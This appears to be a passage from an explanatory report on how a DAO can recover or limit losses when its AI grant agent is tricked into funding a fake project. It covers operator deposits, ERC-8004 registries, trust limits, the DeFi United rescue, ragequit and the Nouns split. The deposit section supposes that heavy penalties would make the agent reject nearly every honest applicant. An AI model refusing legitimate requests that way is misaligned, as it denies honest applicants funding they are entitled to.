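The DAO could require the agent's operator to lock up a deposit and forfeit it if an independent jury finds that the agent funded a fraud. A $100,000 deposit would cover a sixth of the loss in the example. A deposit equal to the agent's $600,000 limit would cover all of it. But if the operator could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, locking it up would cost $60,000 a year, or about $5,000 a grant with one large grant every 30 days. The operator would presumably add this to its fee. The agent could also make two bad grants by day 45, and covering both would take a $1.2 million deposit, which would double the cost.

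The operator also shouldn't be able to withdraw the deposit as soon as the agent stops work. The deposit has to stay locked for about 104 days after the last grant to still be available for 90% of frauds, by the same estimate as for timelocks. A deposit smaller than the spending limit won't deter a dishonest operator, who could invent a project, have the agent pay it $600,000, and lose only the $100,000 deposit.

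It is harder to say whether an operator should pay for an honest mistake. The argument for it is that the operator is best placed to improve the agent, and members may struggle to prove that it was careless. The drawback, as with lawsuits against operators, is that the agent will reject more honest projects. To see how strict it might become, suppose the operator earns a fee F for each honest grant and forfeits D for each fraudulent one. It gains by approving a project only if the chance of fraud is below

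F / (D + F)

That is 4.8% with a $5,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. With a $600,000 deposit, it falls to 0.8%, and the agent would refuse nearly everyone.

Members would accept more risk than that. If an honest project costs $600,000 and is worth $700,000 to them, they gain on average by funding any project with less than about a 14% chance of being fake. The operator would choose the same cutoff if an honest mistake cost it $30,000, six times its fee. A DAO could therefore take $30,000 of the deposit when the agent did its checks but still funded a fake project, and the whole deposit when the logs show that the agent skipped a check the operator had promised.

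### What ERC-8004 offers

A DAO might look for a trustworthy agent in a public register. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three registries for AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. One gives each agent an identity, one collects feedback from its clients, and one records independent checks of its work. The first two have been running since early 2026, although the standard is still a proposal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October.

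Most early registrations gave a client very little information. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
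| Reviewers who appear to be part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The reviewer figures depend partly on which wallets got their first money from the same source, so they may include some genuine reviewers. Even so, a single top-scoring review was enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90. A rejected applicant could ruin an honest agent's score just as easily. Owners can also sell their identities, which are tokens, so a good record may belong to somebody who didn't earn it.

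The third registry seems closest to what a deceived DAO needs, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on any of the three blockchains. The standard also leaves rewards and penalties to whoever builds the checking service, so the registry would hold no deposit. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes an extension that lets a client require checks by several independent operators, but the extension doesn't set penalties either.

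A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8004* described a service called AgentChain that uses real deposits. A worker locks up collateral and submits a result, which anyone can challenge for a limited time. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds if the computation has four billion steps, and the loser forfeits its deposit. This can show that the operator ran the program it promised. But in the example, the agent may have run correctly and relied on false information, in which case its operator would win every challenge.

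*AgentValve* instead limits how much a client can lose. Each participant sets a dollar limit on its trust in others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from payer to recipient can support the full amount. Suppose two earlier grantees each vouch for a new team up to $50,000. The agent could pay that team at most $100,000, however many fake identities the team created to praise itself. This would have prevented most of the loss in the example, though an honest team that nobody knows would struggle to get a large grant.

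### Why DeFi United paid

Outsiders sometimes cover a loss voluntarily. The largest recent case is DeFi United (DeFi is short for decentralised finance), a collection that followed the Kelp theft. The theft left Kelp's rsETH tokens without enough ether to back them, and the thief had used some of the tokens as collateral for loans at Aave. In late April, TokenLogic, which works for Aave's DAO, estimated the gap at about 120,000 ETH (*rsETH Incident Funding Update*, 2026). It expected about 45,000 ETH to come from the frozen ether on Arbitrum and the sale of the thief's collateral, which left the organisers to find the other 75,000.

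By 4 May they had raised more than 137,700 ETH, worth nearly $327 million, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). Some of that still depended on votes and the release of the frozen ether. ForkLog's *DeFi United initiative raises over 300 million following Kelp hack* lists Mantle as the largest donor, but TokenLogic describes Mantle's money as a credit facility. If the total includes both that loan and the frozen ether, as seems likely, at most about 77,000 ETH (56%) came from gifts.

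| Contributor | Amount | Type | Interest in the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mantle | Up to 30,000 ETH | Loan | Aave's market on Mantle's blockchain was affected |
| Aave's DAO | 25,000 ETH | Gift | Its lending markets had bad debt |
| Stani Kulechov | 5,000 ETH | Personal pledge | He founded Aave |
| ether.fi | Up to 5,000 ETH | Contribution from its treasury | It depends on the same markets |
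| Lido's DAO | 2,500 stETH | Gift | Its customers faced losses |

Each of the large contributors in the table had something to protect, though contributors also spoke of principle. Goverland records that ether.fi's foundation called its contribution the right thing to do, as well as an investment in the market it relies on. CryptoPotato's *Aave Mobilizes DeFi Giants to Contain $292M KelpDAO Fallout* quotes Kulechov calling Aave his "life's work". Aave's DAO had also covered about $1.9 million of bad debt in 2022 so that its depositors wouldn't have to.

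Lido's reasons are the best documented. Lido DAO warned that one of its vaults could lose up to about 9,000 ETH if the gap stayed open, and it offered its 2,500 stETH only as part of a package that closed the gap completely. A member pointed out that the vault's depositors would bear those losses, and that Lido itself had only about $3 million at risk there. Its contribution was worth nearly twice that, so Lido was mostly paying to protect its customers and its reputation.

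Opponents called the rescue proposal a bailout and noted that smaller projects had never received one. Another member complained that voting began two hours after the proposal appeared, but voted yes for fear that Lido would be blamed if the rescue collapsed. On Aave's forum, Robby Greenfield wanted Aave to adopt stricter collateral rules before it paid anything, but others replied that users needed help first. A DAO whose agent was deceived has no such emergency, so it can insist on repairing the agent before it refills the grants budget.

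The company behind a technology may also pay when it fails. On 6 September 2026 an attacker took about 4,000 bitcoin from Liquid, a network that issues bitcoin-backed tokens, then returned about 3,400 and demanded a reward for returning the rest. Blockstream, which develops Liquid's underlying technology, refused. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) reports that Blockstream had replaced the missing 600 bitcoin itself by early November.

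A $600,000 grant fraud is unlikely to attract this kind of help. The loss is limited to 3% of one treasury, so no lender fails and no other project's customers lose money. Outsiders might also ask why they should pay for a DAO's decision to let an agent spend without a second signature. The agent's operator is the most likely to help, if it serves many other DAOs and would lose more than $600,000 in business by refusing.

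### Leaving with a share

Members can also protect themselves by leaving. Moloch, a DAO that began funding work on Ethereum in 2019, popularised a rule called "ragequit". A member tells the contract how many shares to destroy, and the contract pays out the same proportion of the treasury. If the treasury holds T and the member destroys s of the DAO's S shares, the payout is

T · s / S

Moloch's original contract waits seven days after a vote before it carries out a proposal, so members who dislike the result can leave first. Members who voted for the proposal have to stay until the contract has processed it. Lido's rage quit is different because its users withdraw ether they staked themselves.

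In the example, someone who owns 1% of the DAO would receive $200,000 by leaving before the payment and $194,000 by leaving after it. Leaving early saves them $6,000, but the remaining members bear a larger share of the loss. If holders of 40% of the shares left first, the treasury would fall to $12 million, and the loss would be 5% of it instead of 3%.

Unlike most of the other remedies, ragequit doesn't require a member to prove fraud or win a vote. But it protects a member from a bad payment only if they notice the problem during the waiting period. In the example, nobody noticed for 45 days, and by then leaving could protect members only from future fraud.

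Leaving too quickly can also be a mistake. With a 180-day stream, a 1% holder who left on day 45, before the DAO cancelled the payments, would give up their $4,500 share of the unpaid $450,000.

Most DAOs don't offer ragequit, so members who want to leave can only sell their tokens to somebody else. If buyers expect more frauds, the price may fall by much more than 3%.

### The Nouns split

Nouns DAO auctions one membership token, called a Noun, every day and puts the proceeds into its treasury. CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023) explains that a new rule let holders of 20% of all Nouns split off into a new DAO with their share of the treasury. Members of the new DAO could then cash out.

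In September, the holders of 472 of the 846 Nouns joined the split, according to ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking*. They took about $27.3 million in ether, or 56% of the treasury. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* reports that the new DAO's holdings fell from 16,750 to 7,700 ETH almost immediately, as each departing holder collected about 35.5 ETH. The balance soon fell below 1,000 ETH, so hardly anyone had wanted a new DAO.

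There was no fraud at Nouns. Some of those who left complained of poor decisions and a lack of leadership, but many wanted the profit. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Nouns DAO fractures in 27 million split* reports that some traders had been buying Nouns for months, hoping to cash out. Nouns had sold for under 30 ETH in mid-August, so someone who bought one then could make over 18% in about a month.

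The traders didn't directly take money from the members who stayed, since each remaining Noun was still backed by about 35 ETH. But earlier buyers, some of whom had paid over 100 ETH, had put that money in to fund projects, and the DAO now had less than half as much to spend.

A fraud could set off the same rush if a DAO's tokens already trade for less than their share of the treasury. The DAO could limit the rush by paying only people who held their tokens before the agent approved the disputed grant. It could also keep, say, 5% of each payout for the members who stay. A 1% holder who left after the fraud would then get $184,300 instead of $194,000, so leaving would make sense mainly for someone who expected the agent's mistakes to cost the DAO at least another 5%.
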